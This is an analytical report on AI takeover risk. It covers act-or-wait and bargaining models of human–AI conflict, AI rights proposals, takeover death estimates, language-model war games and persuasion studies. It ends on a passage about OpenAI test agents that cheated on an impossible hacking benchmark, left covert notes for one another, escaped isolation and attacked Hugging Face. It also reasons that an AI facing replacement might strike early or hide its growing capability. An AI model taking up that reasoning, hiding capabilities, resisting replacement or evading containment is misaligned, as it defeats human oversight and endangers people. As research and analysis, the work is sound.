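Even a small penalty for failure can make waiting the better choice, because an early attempt nearly always fails, whereas a system that waits will usually lose its aims before it has a chance to fail. Developers can use such a penalty to deter an early attempt only if they can threaten something worse than what they already plan to do to the system. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI that expects its owners to shut it down anyway has little to fear from further punishment.

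People could also make compliance more attractive. If a developer offered the system something worth 6 points, such as computing time for its own projects, in exchange for giving up both plans, the system should accept when s is 10%. When s is 20%, the developer would have to offer more than 8 points. A small offer is therefore enough for an AI with poor prospects, but the offer has to grow as those prospects improve.

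Based on the model, an AI about to be retrained or replaced may make an early, visible bid for power despite poor odds. Most such bids would fail and serve as warnings. But if twenty different systems each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. The failures would also be a biased sample, because people would miss the systems that could wait. An investigator who had studied only clumsy attempts might badly underestimate those patient systems.

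Frequent retraining has a similar drawback. It lowers s, which makes a hidden plan less likely to succeed but gives the system more reason to act early. This tradeoff is worthwhile while early attempts are nearly hopeless, but less so as p rises. Developers can keep p down by staging fake opportunities. If half of the apparent openings were traps, a system that couldn't tell the traps from the real openings would have to halve its estimate of success.

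This assumes a system with stable, long-term aims and a fair idea of its chances. Current models may have neither. A system that overestimated its chances would act too early, and one that cared mostly about the near future might not act at all. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt writes that an impatient AI would care less about taking over, because much of the value might be gone by the time it finished, and would be more willing to accept a deal.

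### Why enemies usually bargain

The offer of 6 points illustrates an old problem in the study of war. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should be a deal that leaves both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fail to reach such a deal.

He imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. In general, if the whole prize counts as 1, either side can start a war that A wins with probability p, and fighting does damage worth cA to A and cB to B, then both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. This range is wider when war is more destructive, which leaves more room for a deal.

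The result holds even if neither side is cautious. An AI that was indifferent between keeping its resources and taking an even chance of doubling them or losing them all would still prefer a deal, because fighting would use up or destroy resources. Only a side that liked gambling might choose war. Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide the prize, and he notes that when they can't, they can usually add money or link the issue to another one.

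He finds two convincing reasons why bargaining fails. The first is private information. If each person is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They can't resolve this by telling each other what they know, because each gains from exaggerating their strength or willingness to fight.

The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one side can't credibly promise to keep it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated meetings don't help, because a betrayed gunslinger is dead and can't retaliate. In the formal model, no peaceful deal is self-enforcing if striking first, rather than second, raises A's chance of winning by more than cA + cB. Fearon doubted that this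 explains many wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed.

A shift in power creates another commitment problem. Suppose A will win a war with probability p₁ today and with the higher probability p₂ from the next period on. Let δ be the value of a benefit one period from now compared with the same benefit today. The declining side, B, does better to attack immediately if

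δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)²

Today, A can offer B at most the whole prize for one period. B knows that A will be stronger after that and will demand more, regardless of what it promised.

Suppose A is an AI, B is humanity, and the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war today. With δ at 0.9, controlling everything forever is worth 10 units, and a war would cost people 3 of them, so the right-hand side is 0.03. If people expect the AI's chance to rise only to 12%, the left-hand side is 0.008 and they should keep the peace. If they expect it to rise to 60%, the left-hand side is 0.44 and they should attack, even though the war would destroy nearly a third of everything they value. The threshold is about 14%.

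The declining side in this model fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, rather than a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans, and Russia had no way to commit to restraint. People facing an increasingly capable AI might similarly fear that they will steadily lose influence without any violence.

AI as a whole is growing stronger, which makes people the declining side. They therefore have a reason to strike first by shutting it down, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to hide how fast it is improving. Software can hide its growth more easily than Russia could hide its new railways. But a model that its developer will soon replace is itself the declining side, so it has the motive for a preventive attack. Fearon's theory therefore predicts that an AI will stay hidden while its strength is rising, but fight early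 if its strength is about to fall.

### Could people and AI make a deal?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and concludes that both causes of war would be unusually strong. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there is no past war between people and AI to learn from. Human leaders might also refuse to believe that software could be an opponent, and so put their chance of winning at 100%.

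Power would shift quickly, and perhaps suddenly, because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities can appear abruptly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI. Some bargains would also shift power, which could undermine them. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and one that was allowed some limited self-improvement would become stronger.

Goldstein also argues that such a war would be hard to limit once it began. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that enemies hold back at lines both can recognise, such as a river, a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits last partly because each side can answer a breach in kind. An AI's data centres may be inside human cities, and it may have no cities or civilians of its own, so humans may be unable to answer in kind if it attacks theirs.

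His remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on their growth, varied designs that would make it harder for AI systems to act together, and a territory for AI in a place such as Antarctica. Better measurement addresses only the first cause of war. Fearon's preventive war happens when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and will be, so an accurate forecast of rapid AI progress could give people a clearer reason to attack.

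A reader of the forum post *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, which introduces the paper, objects that a much stronger AI would be like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein largely agrees, and he limits his analysis to the middle range because an overwhelmingly stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. The disagreement is about how long the middle range would last. If AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, as Christiano thinks it could, people would have very little time to make a deal.

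Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. The payoff numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They blame it partly on the law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. A company that owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and the courts will support the company's right to do so.

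An "attack" in this game includes any human attempt to shut down or retrain a system, so an ordinary software update may count as one. It also includes any AI strategy, open or secret, that stops people from pursuing their goals. The game is therefore about whether an AI would try to take power, but not how visibly it would do so. Salib and Goldstein add in a footnote that neither side would want to wait so long that it lost the advantage of striking first, but that a side sure of keeping this advantage would use the delay to plan.

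They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They think a right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough on its own, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew stronger. Courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer drug, and billions of these might make peace worth more to both sides than victory. A single treaty between humanity and AI would be worthless, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. AI systems might keep trading with people even after becoming better than them at everything, because any time an AI spent maintaining servers would be lost to more valuable work.

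The gunslinger example seriously challenges this idea. If betrayal means permanent defeat, the prospect of future trade does not protect the victim. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade changes what the players want, because a dead or ruined trading partner produces nothing. Their game then has two stable outcomes, one where both sides cooperate and one where both attack, and the law helps them settle on cooperation. This works only if an AI expects to gain more from free trading partners than from what it could take by winning. It might instead hope to make defeated people work for it, or to replace them with robots.

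Rights could also help an AI become dangerous, since it could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, conflict is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights postpone it. They admit that the delay could be disastrous if the AI used it to become unbeatable. They suggest that courts should stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if it uses its wealth to become more capable of harming people.

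Their reply depends heavily on the claim that conflict would otherwise be almost certain. In the act-or-wait model, an AI with poor odds and something to lose might never attack. An AI that trades over many years also has to keep its aims for that long. If that raised s from 10% to 90%, the AI would have no reason to attack early, but it would have a 36% chance of winning later. Trade would then have to be worth more than 36 points to prevent conflict, whereas 6 points would have been enough before.

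Scott Alexander explored less formal bargains on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023, after talking to Kokotajlo and others about a world with millions of AI systems and no sudden jump in ability. In one of his stories, a government or company offers an amnesty to misaligned systems that turn themselves in. A system that wanted paperclips, for example, would get a million of them. Researchers could then interview it, work out what had gone wrong in training and recall other copies. A system able to conquer the world wouldn't be interested, but a weaker one that expected to spend its existence under close supervision might prefer what Alexander calls "a nice pension". Kokotajlo worried more about whether humans would keep their side, because a frightened public might demand that the government break its promise. He wanted someone important to set up a framework in advance to make sure they did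 keep it.

In another story, AI systems with many different values come to control most of the economy but keep using existing laws and markets to settle their differences. People end up like Native Americans today, poor and with limited influence but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Alexander gives three reasons why Native Americans keep their remaining land and rights. Some Europeans came to object to taking everything, the tribes could still inflict serious losses in a final conflict, and other minorities would fear for their own rights if the government took away theirs. He thinks the second protection would fade as AI grew stronger. The third would depend on how AI systems divided into factions. If there were only a handful, each made up of copies of one company's model, they could make treaties with one another and leave people out. Kokotajlo put the chance of such a peaceful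 outcome at about 5%.

Alexander's history also suggests why people might not stop building AI when they saw the danger. Native leaders understood the threat from Europeans, but those losing a war often invited them in as allies. Their rivals then had to find European allies of their own.

### How many people would die?

An AI that took over might still leave many people alive. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that a takeover would, on average, kill about half of the people alive at the time, and that it would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction. His estimates exclude cases in which AI systems gain power by making deals with people and largely keeping them. He called his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

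Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The largest is an AI's industrial expansion after it has won. Even if the AI had no wish to harm people, its factories and power stations could make the planet uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans. He puts the expected deaths from this at around 30% of humanity. Yet keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough for the AI to spare people, and he thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have some such motive. He allows that the motive might not always be enough, for instance if several AI systems are racing one another and none can risk the delay.

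The second cause is the takeover itself. If industry hasn't already caused extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The third cause, an AI that actively wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, adds only a 4% chance of extinction.

One reader of the Redwood Research notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, rather than 85%. Extinction would then be the most likely outcome. Neither number comes from data, so the 50% estimate is best read as an argument that takeover and extinction are separate questions.

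Greenblatt argues that weaker AI systems may kill more people during a takeover. A very powerful system could win without much killing and might keep human allies for a while. One that was barely strong enough might use a pandemic to improve its odds, or kill people afterwards because they could still threaten it. Failed attempts could also be deadly. A system that acted early because it faced replacement would therefore be easier to defeat than one that waited, but its attempt might kill more people.

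### War games with language models

Researchers have tried to learn how AI systems behave in a conflict by asking language models to play national leaders. In an influential 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models.

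In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave the models longer games and let them lie. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents.

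| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

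GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. In open-ended games it was restrained and lost every time. When the scenario set a time limit, it won 75% of its games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. In one game it repeatedly threatened more than it carried out for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn against an opponent that had learned to discount its threats. This looks a lot like an AI that fights because it has run out of time. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from the rest of the scenario, and the scenario descriptions included what the players stood to lose.

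Claude's behavior was closer to the treacherous turn. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle levels of escalation, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this in their records of earlier turns but didn't adapt.

Other experiments produced very different results. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) offered models a choice between negotiating, matching a rival's move and escalating. They escalated once in more than 700 valid decisions, apparently because the diplomatic language made them careful. When the same kind of choice concerned a championship and the models were facing a loss, they took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time.

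The largest test so far produced the least dramatic results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In a crisis, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58%), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of crisis questions.

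Even the language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models each made one decision for an invented country that could destroy its rival without any risk of retaliation. Jensen and colleagues varied only the language of the prompt and report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

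That refusal is a good reason not to treat a simulated leader's choices as evidence of an AI's own aims. The researchers supply the country, the enemy and the goal, and a model that escalates may be playing its assigned role well. Payne told his players that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, so some of the recklessness came from his instructions. A model is also trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which leaders in this position talk about windows of opportunity and the danger of looking weak.

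The results matter more for armies that want AI advice, because there, as in the experiments, the user supplies the country and the goal. An adviser that never suggests a concession, or that changes its advice when someone repeats the question, could help start a war even if it had no aims of its own. To test whether a model would fight for itself, experimenters would have to put its future at stake and let it believe the stakes were real.

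## How well can AI persuade and manipulate people now?

Researchers can test AI persuasion by having a model argue with thousands of people and measuring how much their opinions change, but they can't safely run a similar test of open conflict. Most of these experiments test persuasion, which means changing minds through any kind of communication. Fewer test manipulation, which means changing minds by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The two most informative experiments of 2026 seem to conflict. In one, AI out-argued champion debaters. In the other, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against its users' views and barely changed them.

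### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the strongest human persuaders tested so far. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

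AI moved opinions about 13 points towards the side it argued for, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this produced no statistically significant improvement.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The models apparently won by producing many arguments, and there is no sign that they had found a hidden weakness in human psychology. A committee could probably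 remove much of the advantage by limiting the length of an AI's submissions and taking more time to review them.

The AI's effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI can also get people to act. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and Claude raised about 21p more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

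Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest petition signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI that wanted human helpers might therefore not need to change anyone's mind, and could instead find people who already half agreed with it and ask them to act. But signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, so this is weak evidence about whether an AI could get an engineer to hand over a password.

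### Facts, true and false

Earlier work had suggested that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth for at least two months. Many psychologists had thought facts could do little to change such beliefs. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. Each tried to steer quiz takers towards a particular answer, and Claude succeeded more often, whether the answer was right or wrong.

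A common fear was that AI would exploit personal data to persuade people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some of the opponents were told the participant's age, education, politics and other details. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them, but an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error.

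A much larger experiment suggests that using personal details adds little to AI's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Personalisation increased persuasiveness by about 0.4 points, while a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model increased it by about 1.6. Two versions of GPT-4o that were roughly the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points.

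The team also took a small, freely available model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the leading companies' models therefore won't keep persuasive AI away from people who want to misuse it.

The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

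Lying doesn't seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Perhaps a model that has to supply dozens of supporting facts runs out of true ones. People are also poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied. An AI could therefore mislead the people it advises without planning to deceive them, and they might feel well informed.

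*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested AI chatbots during real election campaigns. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and paired each with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. According to Science in Poland, that is about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

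In a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the chatbots spread "uneven inaccuracies" even though they were instructed to be truthful. False claims could therefore hurt one side in an election more than the other, even if no one chose to lie.

| Experiment | People persuaded | Compared with | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
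| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert contest | 4,055 in the UK | A non-political chat | About 13 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | 76,977 in the UK | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2,306 in the US | Views before the chat | 2.3 to 3.9 points among opponents | About a third after more than a month |
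| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | A human opponent | GPT-4 ahead in 64.4% of unequal pairs, with personal details | Not measured |

Models have improved since most of these experiments. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that even in August 2025, four leading models moved opinions by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 in the human condition.

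### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to persuade. They built their own chatbot service and gave 3,160 US voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

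The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of quiet persuasion (0.034). In an imaginary vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would move support by 21 percentage points and the quiet persuasion by one point.

One reason is that people seldom talk to a chatbot about policy. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But the lack of openings can't be the whole explanation, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more of them changed their views no more than the rest. The remarks were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

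Even this restrained effort led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people who think a chatbot is politically biased are harder for it to persuade. A company or an AI that wanted to sway the public secretly would have to choose between persuading people and staying hidden. For example, it was obvious that xAI's chatbot Grok had changed when it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball in May 2025.

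An AI adviser inside an institution would have many more opportunities to persuade people. A finance minister asks about taxes every day, so the adviser wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up, and officials would read its long briefings as part of their job. The eight-week experiment is good evidence that a chatbot would struggle to secretly sway a whole electorate, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one could sway a few officials who depend on it.

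### Testing for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured manipulation separately from how many people changed their minds, because that number doesn't show whether an AI argued honestly. The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements.

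The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier fund. In one condition, they told it to use manipulative tactics, including false promises and appeals to fear. In another, they didn't ask for these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments. The study excluded coercion, such as the blackmail that models have attempted in laboratory tests, because coercion works by restricting people's choices.

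In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the extra manipulation usually made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while speaking ill of outsiders and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, since a model might appeal to guilt because a conversation is already going badly.

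The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. People who discussed supplements with it under the milder instructions were less likely to become more confident in their initial preference than people who read the cards. Results also differed between India and the two Western countries. A developer that tested manipulation only on British voters could miss a problem with Indian investors.

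*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of whether models will try to persuade a user, played by another AI. The 600 topics range from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should abduct people. Leading models did attempt to persuade on harmful topics. This shows that their safety training has gaps, but not that they would succeed in persuading real people.

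The leading developers have treated the risk differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and AI research but none for persuasion.

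The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so they want tests to examine both the techniques a model uses to influence people and the effects. They have a good case, because a developer can count manipulative replies before releasing a model. But their own results show that this count poorly predicts how many people the model would sway.

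### Attachment and invented crowds

People can become attached to a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade them of anything. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers within days. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the next month, and users again campaigned to keep it. OpenAI retired it anyway, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

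There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned this. Its warm and often flattering manner came partly from training on what users liked. But the episode shows how an AI could gain defenders without arguing for its own survival. The campaign delayed the model's removal by about six months. The model's supporters were a small minority of customers with no power over the company, and a similar attachment among officials or engineers might have had more effect.

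AI could also influence people through false identities. In *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned about "swarms" of AI personas on social media. The personas would have lasting identities and memories, coordinate their posts, and adapt to how people responded. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular, and people might change their views because everyone around them seemed to agree.

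The article warns about what such swarms could do but doesn't measure their effect. The Claude agent that invented a second user to sway a software maintainer did not succeed. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to chat with the public by text. Invented personas could raise a subject themselves, which would get around one of the limits that Velez and colleagues found. But they would still have to get past platforms' identity checks and get the attention of people who mostly avoid politics.

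### From one opinion to an institution

A takeover by persuasion would require an AI to steer organisations for years, and none of these experiments comes close to testing that. Participants talked to a stranger about policies they couldn't affect, and had little to lose by changing their minds. A central banker who changes her mind has to explain it to colleagues who haven't spoken to the AI. Her knowledge of the subject may also help her resist persuasion a little. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's advantage was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

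How an institution makes decisions could matter more than how persuasive the AI is. In the same contest, 48% of the people who at first opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Suppose an AI talks separately to five board members who all oppose its plan, and each has a 48% chance of changing their mind. The table compares this with a human persuader who has a 29% chance, the middle of the human range.

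| Votes needed to approve the plan | Chance with AI | Chance with a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 46% | 15% |
| All five | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The AI is about three times as likely as the person to win a majority, but it will almost certainly fail if the decision has to be unanimous. Real board members talk to one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. Discussion could help them spot a bad argument, or it could help a persuaded chair win over the rest. If the AI failed, it could also try again next month.

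Nobody knows whether small effects add up over years. Velez and colleagues surveyed their users every week and found no clear sign that the effect was growing, but their exposure was tiny. Conversation experiments also don't measure the influence an AI adviser would have if it chose which reports people read. Outsiders could audit a widely used chatbot by asking it the same questions over time, but a ministry's private adviser might be visible only to the people it was influencing.

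### Could AI become far more persuasive than any person?

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a *Science* commentary on the 2025 experiments, Argyle judged AI to be a very good persuader but probably not a superhuman one. The 2026 contest has since shown that AI can beat expert humans in text conversations. The remaining dispute is about "superpersuasion", the ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything.

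The best argument that this is possible starts with cult leaders, who have persuaded followers to give up their money, their families and even their lives. No cult leader can do this to everyone, but perhaps most people are susceptible to someone. If so, an AI that could play the right persuader for each listener would be more persuasive than any human, even without new techniques. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, adds that AI will influence much of the information people see. AI could mislead them without lying, as the ministry's adviser did. The post also argues that the truth probably wouldn't win out, and that a second AI arguing the other side probably wouldn't reliably solve the problem.

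The best argument against superpersuasion is that persuasion lacks the fixed rules and reliable feedback of a game like Go. It depends on mood, timing and events that no speaker controls, and people resist when they notice that someone is trying to influence them. Politicians we call geniuses may often have succeeded because they suited the moment. Larger models are only modestly more persuasive, which fits this view. According to Bocconi University's account of another 2025 study, small models can already match humans when each writes a single message, which suggests that there may be a low limit to how persuasive one message can be.

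The objection that AI lacks feedback on what persuades people is getting weaker, as Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that it might. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reply-picking model on about 56,000 conversations. But personalisation added less than half a point, which is a problem for the idea that AI could find the perfect way to persuade each listener. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, even basic knowledge of their politics and their reasons should have helped more. However, the models in that experiment had at most a few facts about each person and a short explanation of their views. An assistant that had processed someone's messages for years would have information about what they were ashamed of and whom they trusted.

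## What have AI agents done against their developers' wishes?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. In its technical report, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the attack because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and independent researchers later studied it.

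In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. When they write that an agent believed or wanted something, they base this on its written reasoning, which may not fully explain its behaviour.

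### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into an assigned program through an assigned weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. In many tasks, though, the weakness was too slight to allow a break-in, which the test's designers hadn't intended. They estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

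About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Agents that got stuck kept going, and many began looking for ways to cheat.

Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Impossible tasks clearly had a lot to do with the misbehaviour, although they don't explain why so many agents went on to help each other.

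Training may explain some of that. In May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking for it in a software store that many agents shared. Other agents found notes like this and replied. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and later found that training had also rewarded some agents for communicating through improvised channels. OpenAI was training the model behind the attack during this period, so that model may have picked up the habit without any AI intending to influence its successors.

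OpenAI's own timeline shows that it missed several chances to stop the agents.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | One team saw some of this around 26 May, but the experiments went on |
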